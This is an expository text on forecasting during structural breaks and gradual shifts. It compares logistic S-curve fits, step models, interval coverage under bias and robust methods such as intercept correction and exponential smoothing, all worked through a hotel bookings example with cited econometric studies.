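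A Bayesian analyst instead assigns a probability to each combination of Δ, τ and κ before seeing the data. This is the prior distribution. The analyst uses the data to raise the probability of combinations that fit well and lower the others. The forecast averages over all the curves that are still plausible, so its interval includes uncertainty about the curve's shape. A least-squares forecast that uses only the best-fitting curve omits this uncertainty.

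### When the change is fast

Few observations fall within a fast transition. Suppose the hotel's midpoint lies exactly between two months. With κ = 3, bookings have gained 3.6 points by the month before the midpoint and 16.4 by the month after. With κ = 6, the gains are 0.9 and 19.1. The two curves differ by 2.7 points in each of these months and by no more than about 0.2 in any other, so the analyst has to estimate κ from two observations. The monthly noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is larger than either difference. Adding later months does not help, although weekly data might.

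In the three inflation models of González and colleagues, seven of the twelve transitions have an estimated speed equal to the highest value in the grid. These estimates show that the changes were fast but not how fast. This uncertainty has little effect on forecasts made after the transition, because the final level is the same for any high speed.

It is also hard to tell whether a shift was sudden or gradual from how easily a test detects it. Boutahar simulated series of 100 observations in which the mean rose from 1 to 2, either at once or along a logistic curve that took 22 periods to go from 10% to 90% of the rise. His test detected the sudden change in 98.8% of samples and the gradual one in 98.4%.

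### When the change is slow

A slow transition is hard to tell from a trend. Suppose the data cover only 40 months in the middle of a long climb. A logistic curve with Δ = 20 and κ = 0.05 and another with Δ = 40 and κ = 0.025 both rise by 0.25 a month at the midpoint, because the slope there is Δκ/4 and Δκ = 1 for both.

If the midpoints coincide, the curves stay within 0.3 points of each other during those 40 months, but the first has 5.4 points left to rise and the second has 15.1. A straight line fits almost as well and has no upper limit. The analyst can therefore estimate the slope accurately without knowing whether the series is about to level off.

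### Before the midpoint

The most serious problem for a forecaster is that the early part of a logistic curve contains very little information about the final level. The reason is visible in the formula. The logistic function can be written as

σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)

Well before the midpoint, x is negative and e^x is small, so the denominator is close to 1 and σ(x) is close to e^x. Therefore

Δ·σ(κ(t − τ)) ≈ Δ·e^(−κτ)·e^(κt)

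Only e^(κt) changes with time. Δ and τ appear only in the product Δ·e^(−κτ), so early data can determine the product but not Δ and τ separately. Doubling Δ has no visible effect on the early data if the midpoint also moves later by ln 2/κ, which is 1.39 months for the hotel. For example, Δ = 20 with τ = 6 gives nearly the same product as Δ = 40 with τ = 7.39. The rescaled curve that Katz uses for booking data has the same weakness.

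The approximation's error contains the information about Δ. The exact curve equals the exponential multiplied by 1 − G, so it falls below the exponential by a fraction G, the share of the transition already completed. For the hotel, the shortfall is 27% in month 4, or about 2 points. An analyst who knew κ and had very clean data could use this shortfall to estimate Δ. But κ is usually unknown too, and a slightly lower κ also slows the growth. The last column of the table shows a curve with κ = 0.45.

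| Gain by month | Δ = 20, τ = 6, κ = 0.5 | Δ = 40, τ = 7.39, κ = 0.5 | Δ = 80, τ = 9.8, κ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| 12 | 19.1 | 36.4 | 58.3 |
| Final | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Through month 4, the curve that ends at 180 bookings is closer to the hotel's true path than the one that ends at 140.

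A Bayesian calculation shows when the data begin to distinguish the curves. Suppose only the first two curves are possible, each has a prior probability of 50%, and bookings happen to lie exactly on the first. With noise of 5, the probability of the first curve is still 50% after month 4, then 57% after month 6 and 91% after month 8. The prior therefore determines the month 4 forecast of the final level, which is about 130 (the average of 120 and 140) with a prior of 50% for the first curve and about 124 with a prior of 80%.

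On a symmetric curve, monthly gains peak at the midpoint, so doubling the gain up to that point gives the total gain. But the peak is hard to see until well after it has passed, because the hotel's largest monthly gain is about 2.4 points and the difference between two noisy months has a standard deviation of 7. The curve may also be asymmetric. *Unit Roots and Asymmetric Smooth Transitions* (Sollis, Leybourne and Newbold, 1999) allows for a slow start and a rapid finish. In that case, growth peaks when more than half of the change has happened, and doubling the gain gives too high a final level.

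The same problem affects the starting level if the data begin too late. In the UK inflation model of González and colleagues, the first transition lowers the mean by 30.6 points from 34.1%, but its midpoint is only 1% of the way into the sample. No observation therefore comes from a period when the mean was near 34.1%, whereas years of data support the level after the transition, 3.5%. The reported standard errors of the starting level and the drop are only about 1 point, but they leave out most of the uncertainty caused by the missing early data, because González and colleagues calculate them with the midpoint and speed held fixed.

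### How uncertain are fitted S-curves?

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured these uncertainties with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point has a precision better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis later quoted the same result with 95% confidence, from 40,000 fits.

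The hotel would not meet these conditions. At the midpoint its bookings have gained 10 points, so 10% precision means an error of 1 point, but its monthly noise is 5 points. The rule also assumes that the series follows a logistic curve, since Debecker and Modis studied simulated data.

Modis reports that fitted curves tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noise makes this bias worse. To compensate, he fits several curves, weighting the data points differently each time, and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. He replies to critics that this was within the expected error at 95% confidence. That is a fair defence of one forecast, but choosing the highest of several curves is a matter of judgment, and the published error tables may not apply to it.

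The choice of series can matter even more than these errors. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to the running total of the same data. Quarterly revenue levels off in the first forecast but eventually falls to zero in the second, because the total stops growing. He calls the forecasts "dramatically different".

In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied the problem with an epidemic model instead of a logistic curve. Their model divides the population into susceptible, confined, infected and removed groups, and a lockdown can either stop the epidemic or only slow it. They fitted it to active COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020, using uniform priors from 0 to 1 per day for the infection and removal rates and from 0 to 5 per day for the rates of entering and leaving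 confinement.

The model fitted the past data well, but its forecasts diverged, with a 26% probability that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% probability that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but this does not prove the 26% wrong, because Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues then generated complete, noise-free data from the model and still found that widely different futures were compatible with the growth phase. Adding more observations did not always narrow the range.

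They also point out that logistic curves cannot describe an epidemic that slows without stopping. Every rising logistic curve levels off, so an analyst who had fitted one here would have obtained a final level regardless of the data. The interval around that level might have been narrower, but only because the assumed shape ruled out the outcome to which the epidemic model gave a probability of 74%.

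### Information from outside the series

Early data cannot determine the final level, so forecasters need another source for it. González and colleagues use the central bank's inflation target. They add artificial observations on a straight line from the latest inflation rate to the target and give more weight to those nearer the forecast date. The fitted curve then has to pass near the target as well as through the data. The forecaster decides how much the artificial observations count.

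One forecast of euro area inflation in May 2010 used data up to May 2008 and a target of 2%. When the target had 10% of the weight, only the 90% forecast region included 2%. When it had 60%, the 50% and 70% regions did too. Each region then split into two separate intervals, one near the target and one near the level implied by the data, a disagreement that a single average would have hidden.

González and colleagues tested these three-year forecasts on later data against those of an ordinary autoregression. The autoregression's forecasts were too high for both the euro area and the UK because they returned to a long-run mean that included the high inflation of the 1980s. Its intervals were also wider. But they caution that the comparison is not straightforward, because forecasts tied to a target will look good when the central bank meets it and may be of little use when it does not.

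Other series can also supply information. Capuano and Wagner's S-curve model gives each person separate first and last levels but estimates a common midpoint and speed, which helps the calculation converge. A hotel chain could do the same if some of its hotels had already completed a similar transition. Sharing τ and κ would largely solve the problem of the final level, because Δ would then be the only unknown in the product, but the new transition would have to run at the same pace as the old ones.

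## Forecast errors while the series is still adjusting

In month 4 the forecaster cannot tell from the data where the hotel's bookings will settle, but the hotel still needs forecasts for next month and next year. The size and sign of the forecast errors depend on the assumed shape of the change and on where the forecaster gets the final level.

### When the true change is slow

The table compares four forecasts made in month 4, assuming that bookings follow the hotel's slow path (Δ = 20, τ = 6, κ = 0.5) and, for now, that there is no noise. The estimated step forecast stays at 103.2, the average of months 1 to 4. The informed step forecast is 120 from month 5 on, the correct final level, which comes from an outside source.

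Both logistic forecasts have the wrong ceiling. The high curve, the earlier one with Δ = 40 and τ = 7.39, nearly matches the true path in the first months. The low curve has Δ = 10.8, τ = 4 and κ = 0.73, and stays within half a point of the true path through month 4.

| Month | Bookings | Error of estimated step (103.2) | Error of informed step (120) | Error of high logistic (ceiling 140) | Error of low logistic (ceiling 110.8) |
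|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 107.6 | +4.3 | −12.4 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 112.4 | +9.2 | −7.6 | −5.6 | +2.7 |
| 9 | 116.4 | +13.1 | −3.6 | −11.3 | +5.8 |
| 12 | 119.1 | +15.8 | −0.9 | −17.3 | +8.3 |
| 24 | 120.0 | +16.8 | 0.0 | −20.0 | +9.2 |

The estimated step lags behind bookings, the informed step runs ahead of them, and the high logistic overshoots. The informed step's errors shrink as the horizon lengthens, while the other forecasts' errors grow, so the ranking changes with the horizon. The high logistic is more accurate than the informed step through month 7 and the estimated step through month 10, but by month 12 it is the least accurate of the four.

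Over months 5 to 12, the RMSFE is 11.9 for the estimated step, 11.1 for the high logistic, 6.7 for the informed step and 5.5 for the low logistic. A forecaster who compared the forecasts only over those months would choose the low logistic, even though its final level is more than 9 points too low.

Underestimating the ceiling is also the more common mistake, at least in Modis's experience. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, add that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. The hotel has gained 5.4 points by month 4, and doubling that gives the low curve's 10.8. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. One of their examples is the repeated forecasts that world oil production would soon peak, made while production kept rising.

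Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the problem by drawing five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeating this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages look more accurate than they should because the prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2, so its mean was already 1. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, some people trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

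### Updating the forecast each month

Forecasters normally re-estimate the step as new data arrive, but this helps less than one might expect. If each estimate averages all months since the break, the one-month-ahead error grows from 4.3 in month 5 to 9.2 in month 9. The error is still 4.9 in month 24, long after bookings have settled, because the average includes the months when they were still rising.

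Re-estimating a richer model can fail for a similar reason. Castle and colleagues simulated an autoregression in which a second variable began to affect the series only at the break. When they included this variable but estimated the model on the whole sample, its estimated effect stayed close to zero, although the true value was 1, because nearly all of the data came from before the break. When they estimated the effect from post-break data alone, they came close to the true value with only one to four observations.

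Knowing the right shape does not remove the error either. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, considered estimating the rest of a break while it is in progress. In their later chapter they work out a case where the forecaster knows that the change is exponential and when it began, but not its size or speed. After one month of post-break data, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

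[Δ·r·(1 − r)]² + 2s²

where r is the fraction of the gap that remains after each month and s is the standard deviation of the noise. For the hotel's geometric path, Δ = 20 and r = 0.8. One observation cannot determine both size and speed, so the model misses the second month's gain of 3.2 points. With s = 2, the RMSFE is 4.3. A forecaster who ignored the break would have an RMSFE of about 7.5, so modelling it is worthwhile. But simply repeating the latest observation would also give 4.3.

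### When the true change is a jump

Now suppose bookings jumped to 120 in month 1, but the forecaster had fixed the slow curve in advance. The forecast is 16.4 points too low in month 3, 10 points too low in month 6 and 3.6 points too low in month 9. These errors come from fixing τ and κ. If the forecaster estimates both parameters instead, four months of bookings near 120 are enough to rule out a midpoint in month 6, and the fitted curve becomes almost a step.

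The logistic curve's flexibility makes the forecast more variable. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the average of four months has a standard error of 1. If the curve's midpoint and speed adjust to match months 1 and 2, only months 3 and 4 are left to estimate the final level, and the standard error rises to about 1.4.

A flexible curve can also fit noise as if it were growth. Suppose the values for the first four months are 117, 119, 121 and 122. A step model forecasts 119.8, while a rising curve fits the data better and levels off above 121. The resulting error is small compared with the 16-point error from imposing the wrong speed, so estimating the speed is safer if the change might have been sudden.

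Katz tested this kind of flexibility in simulations with 60 months before the break and 60 after it. When the true κ was 3, the average estimate was about 1.2, so a transition that took 1.5 months was estimated to take almost four. The 80% intervals for the underlying mean still contained it about 79% of the time.

The estimates of κ reflect the prior more than the data. The prior had a median of 1, and the estimates averaged between 0.8 and 1.2 whether the true value was 0.1 or 3. The fits also used five years of data from after the break, so they show that a logistic model can describe a completed jump, but they don't show that it can forecast well from month 4.

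### What bias does to an interval

Suppose the monthly noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, instead of the 5 in earlier examples. An 80% interval then extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 2.6 points, either side of the forecast. In month 7, the forecast from the estimated step is about 9 points too low, so bookings fall inside the interval only if noise lowers them by at least 6.4 points. The probability of that is about 1 in 1,500.

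For any bias b and noise standard deviation s, the coverage of an 80% interval is

Φ(1.28 − b/s) − Φ(−1.28 − b/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A bias of 1 point lowers coverage only to 75%, but 2 points lower it to 60% and 4 points to 24%. The estimated step's coverage is therefore 19% in month 5 and under 2% in month 6. Noisier data hide the problem, because their intervals are wider to begin with. With a standard deviation of 5, a bias of 9 still leaves coverage at 30%.

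Kaplan and Liu (2025) state in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* that an interval centred on a biased estimate and based on that estimate's own standard error always contains the true value less often than its stated level. Katz gives the same explanation for why the 80% intervals from a step model of bookings in 2020 contained only about 66% of outcomes. The model applied the full shift at once while bookings were still adjusting, and its intervals were too narrow.

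One remedy is to widen the interval to allow for the bias. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026), a paper on combining the results of several studies, replaces the usual normal multiplier with a quantile of the folded normal distribution, which is the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value. If the hotel's bias could be as large as 9 points in either direction, an 80% interval would need to extend 10.7 points on each side instead of 2.6. At 21.4 points, the interval would be wider than the 20-point shift itself and of little use for planning.

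Another remedy is to base the width on the RMSFE, which includes bias, instead of the standard deviation. With a bias of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, the RMSFE is 9.2, and an 80% interval based on it covers 92% of outcomes. But a 50% interval built the same way covers only 8%. Kaplan and Liu find the same pattern with their version of this method, which works well at 95% confidence but can fail almost completely below 68%.

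Neither remedy corrects the centre of the interval. If the forecaster has reason to think the forecast is too low, moving it up helps more than widening the interval equally on both sides.

### How the width should change with the horizon

A logistic forecast should have a wider interval than noise alone would imply, because its parameters are also uncertain, and the effect of each parameter's uncertainty depends on the horizon. On the hotel's true curve, an error of one month in τ moves the forecast by 2.5 points at the midpoint, 0.5 in month 12 and almost nothing in month 24. An error of 0.1 in κ has no effect at the midpoint and its largest effect, about 0.9 points, around month 9. An error in Δ matters more as the transition proceeds and eventually shifts the forecast by the full amount of the error.

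The table shows the total width of an 80% interval under three assumptions, with a noise standard deviation of 2. In the third column, the errors in Δ, τ and κ are independent, with standard deviations of 5 points, one month and 0.1. In the last column, the true curve and the high logistic are equally likely, which is close to what the data imply in month 4.

| Month | Noise only | Independent errors in Δ, τ and κ | Two equally likely curves |
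|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 20.7 |
| 24 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 23.4 |

Treating the errors in Δ and τ as independent makes the forecast interval too wide for next month and too narrow for next year. In early data, a high estimate of Δ usually comes with a late estimate of the midpoint τ, and their effects on short-run forecasts nearly cancel. By month 24 the midpoint no longer affects the forecast, so nothing offsets the error in Δ. A forecaster therefore has to use the joint distribution of the parameters, as a Bayesian forecast does.

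*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when simulated data cover only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve. The initial size and growth rate are easier to estimate. The uncertainty about the ceiling is a problem because planners often use growth curves for medium- and long-term forecasts, where the ceiling matters most, as Meade and Islam (1995) point out in *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts*.

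The interval also depends on the shapes the forecaster allows. Sandberg and colleagues warn of "spurious certainty" when an analyst fits a curve whose early part determines its ceiling, but the process behind the data may not work that way. Katz measured the effect of a wrong shape by fitting a one-way transition to simulated shifts, some of which later partly reversed. The 80% intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes when the shift did not reverse, 75.9% when half of it reversed and 72.9% when four-fifths did. These figures are averages over the whole series, half of which came before the break, so coverage during the reversal was probably lower.

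### Intervals that adjust after misses

Some methods set the width from recent forecast errors instead of a model of the break. Conformal prediction builds an interval from the quantiles of past errors. Its adaptive version also changes the target after each outcome:

new miss rate = old miss rate + γ·(target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the working miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by half a point.

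In simulations with an abrupt shift, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that the standard method failed, while the adaptive method and several others that emphasise recent data restored the intended coverage. This coverage is an average, so it can hide failures during the adjustment period.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, tracked interval coverage as the series shifted. Coverage fell sharply after each change in the mean, with larger drops for larger shifts and longer horizons. The horizon matters because the hotel cannot check a three-month forecast made in month 4 until month 7. The intervals then widened abruptly and narrowed again as errors from the new level accumulated.

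For the largest mean shift, coverage took 102 steps to recover for one-step-ahead forecasts and 131 for five-step-ahead forecasts. Part of this delay probably arises because El Halabi and Brandt average coverage over 100 observations in their main charts. Using the latest 100 errors instead of 250 shortened the recovery in 24 of 28 settings. Even so, 100 monthly observations cover more than eight years, so an adaptive method would have little time to help during the hotel's adjustment period.

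### When leading and lagging cost different amounts

Suppose that in month 4 the hotel sets its staffing for months 5 to 12, following one of the four forecasts exactly. The table shows the total costs when each point of bookings per month costs three times as much for one kind of error as for the other.

| Forecast | Total cost if shortages cost 3 and surpluses cost 1 | Total cost if shortages cost 1 and surpluses cost 3 |
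|---|---|---|
| Estimated step | 271 | 90 |
| Informed step | 44 | 132 |
| High logistic | 78 | 233 |
| Low logistic | 112 | 37 |

The informed step is the cheapest forecast when shortages are expensive, but it costs more than the estimated step when surpluses are expensive. Although its final level is right, the hotel would be paying staff to serve guests who have not arrived yet.

With a full forecast distribution, the hotel can choose its staffing directly. The cheapest level is the quantile equal to

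shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If staff shortages cost the hotel three times as much as overstaffing, it should staff for the 75th percentile of the forecast. This is only 1.3 points above the central forecast when the only uncertainty is noise with a standard deviation of 2. But if the true curve and the high logistic are equally likely, the 75th percentile for month 12 is about 136. If overstaffing cost three times as much as shortages instead, the hotel should staff for the 25th percentile, which is about 119, or 17 points lower.

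The cost of leading also depends on whether a surplus keeps its value. A hotel that buys bed linen too early can use it when the guests arrive, so it mainly pays extra for storage and finance. It cannot save unused staff hours or fresh food in the same way.

If the hotel can change its staffing every month, it needs only a forecast for the next month, for which the informed step is the worst of the four. The informed step is the best of the four at forecasting the level in month 24, which matters more for a decision that the hotel cannot easily reverse, such as a long lease on extra rooms.

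## Forecasting methods that assume neither shape

A hotel that needs a forecast only for next month does not have to choose a shape. In month 4 it can forecast that next month's bookings will equal this month's, regardless of what caused the change or where it is heading. This is the simplest robust forecast, one that recovers quickly after a break without modeling the break's shape. The drawback is that methods that react quickly to real changes also react to noise.

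### Repeating the last value

On the slow path, bookings are 105.4 in month 4. Repeating that value gives errors of +2.2 in month 5, +7.1 in month 7, +11.0 in month 9 and +13.7 in month 12. The RMSFE over months 5 to 12 is 9.9, compared with 11.9 for the estimated step and 6.7 for the informed step.

The last-value forecast does much better if the hotel repeats it every month. Each one-month error is then that month's gain, which never exceeds 2.4 points, while the estimated step's one-month error reaches 9.2 points in month 9. If bookings jump to 120 in month 1, the last-value forecast is 20 points too low in that month and correct in every later month.

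When the data are noisy, the forecast error includes the noise in both the latest month and the month being forecast. If the level is steady and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the RMSFE is 7.1 instead of 5. The hotel's forecasts have this extra error every month, even in years when nothing changes.

Over longer horizons, the last-value forecast is as flat as a step model's. It requires no assumption about how the shift began, but a hotel that uses it to budget for next year is assuming that the shift is already over.

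### Differencing and intercept correction

A forecaster with an autoregression can make the equation itself robust. Subtracting last month's equation from this month's gives

y_t − y_{t−1} = ρ·(y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}) + ε_t − ε_{t−1}

The constant has dropped out, and so has the old equilibrium mean. If T is the latest month, the forecast for month T+1 is y_T + ρ·(y_T − y_{T−1}).

Suppose the constant in the hotel's autoregression jumps from 20 to 24 after month 0, with ρ = 0.8, so that bookings rise from 100 to 104 in month 1. The old equation forecasts 103.2 for month 2, while the differenced equation correctly forecasts 104 + 0.8·4 = 107.2.

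Intercept correction keeps the old equation but adds its latest error to the next forecast. The old equation predicted 100 for month 1 and the actual value was 104, so the error was 4. Its forecast for month 2 is 103.2, which intercept correction raises to 103.2 + 4 = 107.2. For this equation, the two methods always give the same one-month forecast.

For forecasts further ahead, the forecaster has to decide how long to keep adding the correction. If it applies to every future month, the forecasts climb to 120, but if it applies only to month 2, they fall back towards 100. In choosing, the forecaster is again assuming something about whether the break lasts, and it is easy to do this without noticing.

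The correction also contains the latest random shock, which doubles the variance of the forecast error. If the uncorrected equation is wrong by m points each month and the shocks have a standard deviation of s, the RMSFE is √(m² + s²) without the correction and √(2s²) with it. Correcting therefore helps only if m is larger than s. For the hotel, m is 4, even though the whole shift is 20. If s is 2, the correction lowers the RMSFE from 4.5 to 2.8, but if s is 5, the correction raises the RMSFE from 6.4 to 7.1. A permanent correction is even riskier over long horizons, because one extra point of noise in the latest month adds five points to the forecast of the final level.

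Smoothing the correction by averaging the last two errors lowers the variance of the forecast error from 2s² to 1.5s², but it delays the full correction by a month. After month 1 the average is only 2, because the error before the break was zero.

### Giving recent data more weight

Exponential smoothing updates an estimate of the level by a fraction α of the latest error:

new level = old level + α·(latest value − old level)

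With α = 1, the formula gives the last-value forecast. With a smaller α, it gives a weighted average of all past values, in which the weight is multiplied by 1 − α for each month of age. STOPBREAK uses the same formula but sets α according to the size of the error.

A rolling window gives equal weight to the last few months and none to earlier ones. Its length is hard to choose, so some forecasters average the forecasts from windows of every possible length. The latest month appears in every window and the oldest in only one, so older months get less weight in the average.

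The table compares these methods for the hotel in month 4. Bookings stay at 100 until month 0 and then follow the slow path. The differenced autoregression has ρ = 0.8. The last two columns include noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5.

| Method | Forecast for month 5 | Error in month 5 | Error in month 12 | Month 5 RMSFE, noise of 2 | Month 5 RMSFE, noise of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 105.4 | +2.2 | +13.7 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
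| Differenced autoregression | 106.8 | +0.8 | +7.9 | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| Exponential smoothing (α = 0.5) | 104.0 | +3.6 | +15.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Average over windows of 1 to 12 months | 102.5 | +5.0 | +16.5 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Estimated step (average of months 1 to 4) | 103.2 | +4.3 | +15.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

The differenced autoregression is the most accurate method without noise and the least accurate when the noise is 5. At that noise level, the other four methods are within 0.6 points of each other for month 5, so a hotel with noisy bookings gains little from choosing carefully among them.

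Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, work out which weights minimize the expected squared error of the next forecast. They start with a level that moves a little every month in an unpredictable direction. In a long sample, the best weights are then those of exponential smoothing, with

(typical monthly change in the level) / (standard deviation of the noise) = α/√(1 − α)

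If the level typically moves half as much as the noise, α should be about 0.39. Forecasters often use values of 0.05 or less, which suit a level that moves about a twentieth as much as the noise or less. With α = 0.05, the forecast has reached only 103.7 four months after a jump from 100 to 120.

No single α suits an S-curve, because the level hardly changes at the start and end but changes quickly in the middle. The changes also all go in the same direction, which violates the assumption behind the formula and makes the smoothed forecast lag throughout the climb.

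For a single jump, the best weights take only two values. Each observation after the break should count

1 + n·(shift/noise)²

times as much as each observation before it, where n is the number of observations before the break. Suppose the hotel has 96 months of data from before the jump and four from after it. If the jump is 20 points and the noise is 5, the old data should receive only 1.5% of the total weight, so discarding them is nearly ideal. If the jump is 2.5 points, they should receive 49%. They are slightly biased, but there are so many of them that they still improve the forecast.

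Pesaran and colleagues also find that after several breaks, the latest regime need not receive the highest weight. If an intermediate regime was higher than the latest one, extra weight on an older regime that was lower can cancel the bias.

They compare methods on a sample with 95 observations before a jump and five after it. For a jump of twice the noise's standard deviation, using only the post-break data reduces the mean squared error to 26% of that of a full-sample average. Averaging across windows reduces it only to 83%, and exponential smoothing with α = 0.05 to 87%. For a jump of half the standard deviation, all three methods reduce the error to about 97%.

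This comparison unfairly favors the post-break forecast, which uses the true break date. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while exponential smoothing and weights averaged over all possible break dates did well.

### Could the forecaster have seen it coming?

Robust methods accept that the forecaster will miss the break itself. In their 2011 chapter, Castle and colleagues treat them as a last resort, after a list of conditions for doing better:

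1. The break is predictable.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. That information is available at the forecast origin.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. The forecaster has a workable way to select the model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, with a reliable measure of their uncertainty.
7. If the break was not foreseen, the forecaster can predict its progress while it is under way.
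8. Failing that, a robust method prevents the errors from continuing.

Forecasting a break in advance requires all of the first six. Castle and colleagues illustrate them with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. At the time, nobody had the information needed to predict the earthquake. Once it had happened, the arrival of the waves was predictable from physics, but the Indian Ocean lacked the warning devices already present in the Pacific.

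The financial crisis of 2007–2009 is a less clear-cut case. Some of its causes, such as subprime lending, were visible beforehand, but others, including the scale of off-balance-sheet loans, became known only later. The collapse of Lehman Brothers also depended on a policy decision that could have gone the other way. A trusted forecast of a crisis might also lead people to prevent it, and the forecast would then look wrong.

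To test whether breaks are easier to forecast when they resemble earlier ones, Castle and colleagues generated data from a smooth-transition autoregression and forecast it with the same type of model. That model clearly beat a plain autoregression and the last-value forecast only for moderate breaks at the forecast origin. When breaks were small, or large but rare, the simpler forecasts were often better, even though a smooth-transition model had generated the data.

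### Seven forecasts of one break

Castle and colleagues then compared seven ways of forecasting one step ahead during a new break. They used the simulation mentioned earlier, with 1,000 series of 100 periods and a second variable that begins to affect each series in period 95. The expected level then rises by the same increments as in the hotel's autoregression, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

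| Forecast | Average error from period 95 on |
|---|---|
| True equation with the true coefficients | 0, but nobody could make this forecast in practice |
| Old equation, never re-estimated | 4 in every period |
| Old equation, re-estimated on all data | 4 at first, falling after two periods |
| True equation, re-estimated on all data | about 4 at first, then falling |
| True equation, new effect estimated on post-break data | 4 for two periods, then falling |
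| Last value | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0 |
| Old equation with intercept correction | 4 in period 95, then close to 0 |

Re-estimating the old equation on all the data helps because the estimate of ρ drifts from 0.8 towards 1, which gradually turns the equation into a last-value forecast.

Intercept correction was the most accurate of the feasible methods until period 100, with an average absolute error of about 1.5, compared with 4.1 for the uncorrected equation. Averaging the last two errors did not improve accuracy. The ranking depends on the size of the break. When the initial error equaled one standard deviation of the shocks, most methods had a similar RMSFE and the last-value forecast was the best. When it was 0.8 standard deviations, intercept correction was worse than the uncorrected equation.

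The test suits intercept correction, because the new variable acts on average like a one-time jump in the constant. But a gradual change would have added little error to its one-step-ahead forecasts. If the hotel's constant rose from 20 to 24 along the S-curve, each correction would be a month out of date, but it would lag the constant by at most 0.5, the largest rise in any month.

### When the shape and the date are known

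Repeating the last value can be as accurate as forecasting with knowledge of the break's shape. One month after the exponential break described earlier begins, a forecaster who knows its form and date, but not its size or speed, has the same expected squared error as one who repeats the last value. Castle and colleagues show that intercept correction gives the same result.

All three methods forecast the current level. One observation is not enough to separate the size of the shift from its speed, so the true model can do no better than repeat that level. Adding the latest error to the old mean gives the same forecast.

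With a second observation, the forecasts differ. On the hotel's geometric path, Δ is 20 and a fraction r = 0.8 of the gap remains after each month. With noise of 2, the formulas in the chapter give an RMSFE of 3.8 for the last value and 4.8 for a correction that averages the two errors. Ignoring the break gives about 10. With noise of 5, the averaged correction is slightly better than the last value, at 7.4 against 7.5. Castle and colleagues had to simulate the estimated true model at this stage. It did better than the averaged correction, but the three methods remained similar for up to four periods.

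These results cover only one-step forecasts, and knowing the shape matters most at longer horizons. After two months on the geometric path, bookings are at 107.2. The last-value forecast stays at that value, 12.8 points below the final level. Without noise, a forecaster using the true model can calculate from the monthly gains of 4 and 3.2 that r is 0.8 and the final level is 120.

But noise can ruin that calculation. If the first month is one point too high and the second one point too low, the implied final level is 106.6. If the errors are the other way round, the implied r is above 1, which would mean bookings grow ever faster without limit. So knowing the shape may still help with long-range forecasts, despite the tie one step ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be good.

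Some robust forecasts extend far ahead. Castle and colleagues describe how Ofcom, the British communications regulator, needed forecasts of television advertising revenue for the next 40 quarters to set a licence fee. New channels and internet advertising were changing the market just before the forecast origin in 2003. Unlike a last-value forecast, a differenced model can extend a recent movement. One such model picked up some of the market change and forecast a decline over the following decade, although the economy was healthy.

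### Break models against robust methods on real data

*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compares two groups of models on 60 US series from 1959 to 2011. One group models breaks explicitly, with parameters that shift at random dates or drift. The other consists mainly of autoregressions estimated on rolling windows or on all the data. About three quarters of the series had at least one break.

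A break model had the lowest RMSFE for 85% of the quarterly series one quarter ahead and 77% a year ahead, and for 67% of the monthly series at both one and twelve months. The advantage was smaller than these percentages suggest. The best break model usually beat the best alternative by less than 5%, and the average differences were not statistically significant. For the quarterly series, the break group also had more models, which gave it more chances to include the best one.

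The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored the whole forecast distribution, using the negative log score. Models without explicit breaks were best for about 80% of the quarterly series, 95% of the monthly series one month ahead, and all of the monthly series a year ahead. Most of the best models used rolling windows. Again, the average differences were not significant.

Bauwens and colleagues think the break models' distributions were too wide or too narrow, because their central forecasts were about as good. A rolling window estimates the noise from recent data only, which may suit series whose volatility changes. A hotel that wants a staffing range might therefore prefer a different method from a hotel that wants a single number.

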